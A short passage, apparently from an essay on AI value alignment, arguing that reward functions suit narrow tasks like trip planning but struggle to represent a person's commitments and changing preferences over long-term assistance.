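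A defender can distinguish a promise Ben breaks face to face from one he arranged in advance to break. That may describe his sense of obligation correctly, but nobody would have known to include the distinction without first asking Ben what he thinks he owes people. His other commitments may require further distinctions.

How much this matters depends on the task. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues accept reward functions for narrow tasks such as buying groceries or planning a trip, where people usually know how to trade quality against cost or time against comfort. A travel planner can give each of these factors a weight without modeling why a user likes window seats. An assistant that worked with the same person for twenty years would need utilities for the many ways that person's wants might change, including changes the assistant itself caused.
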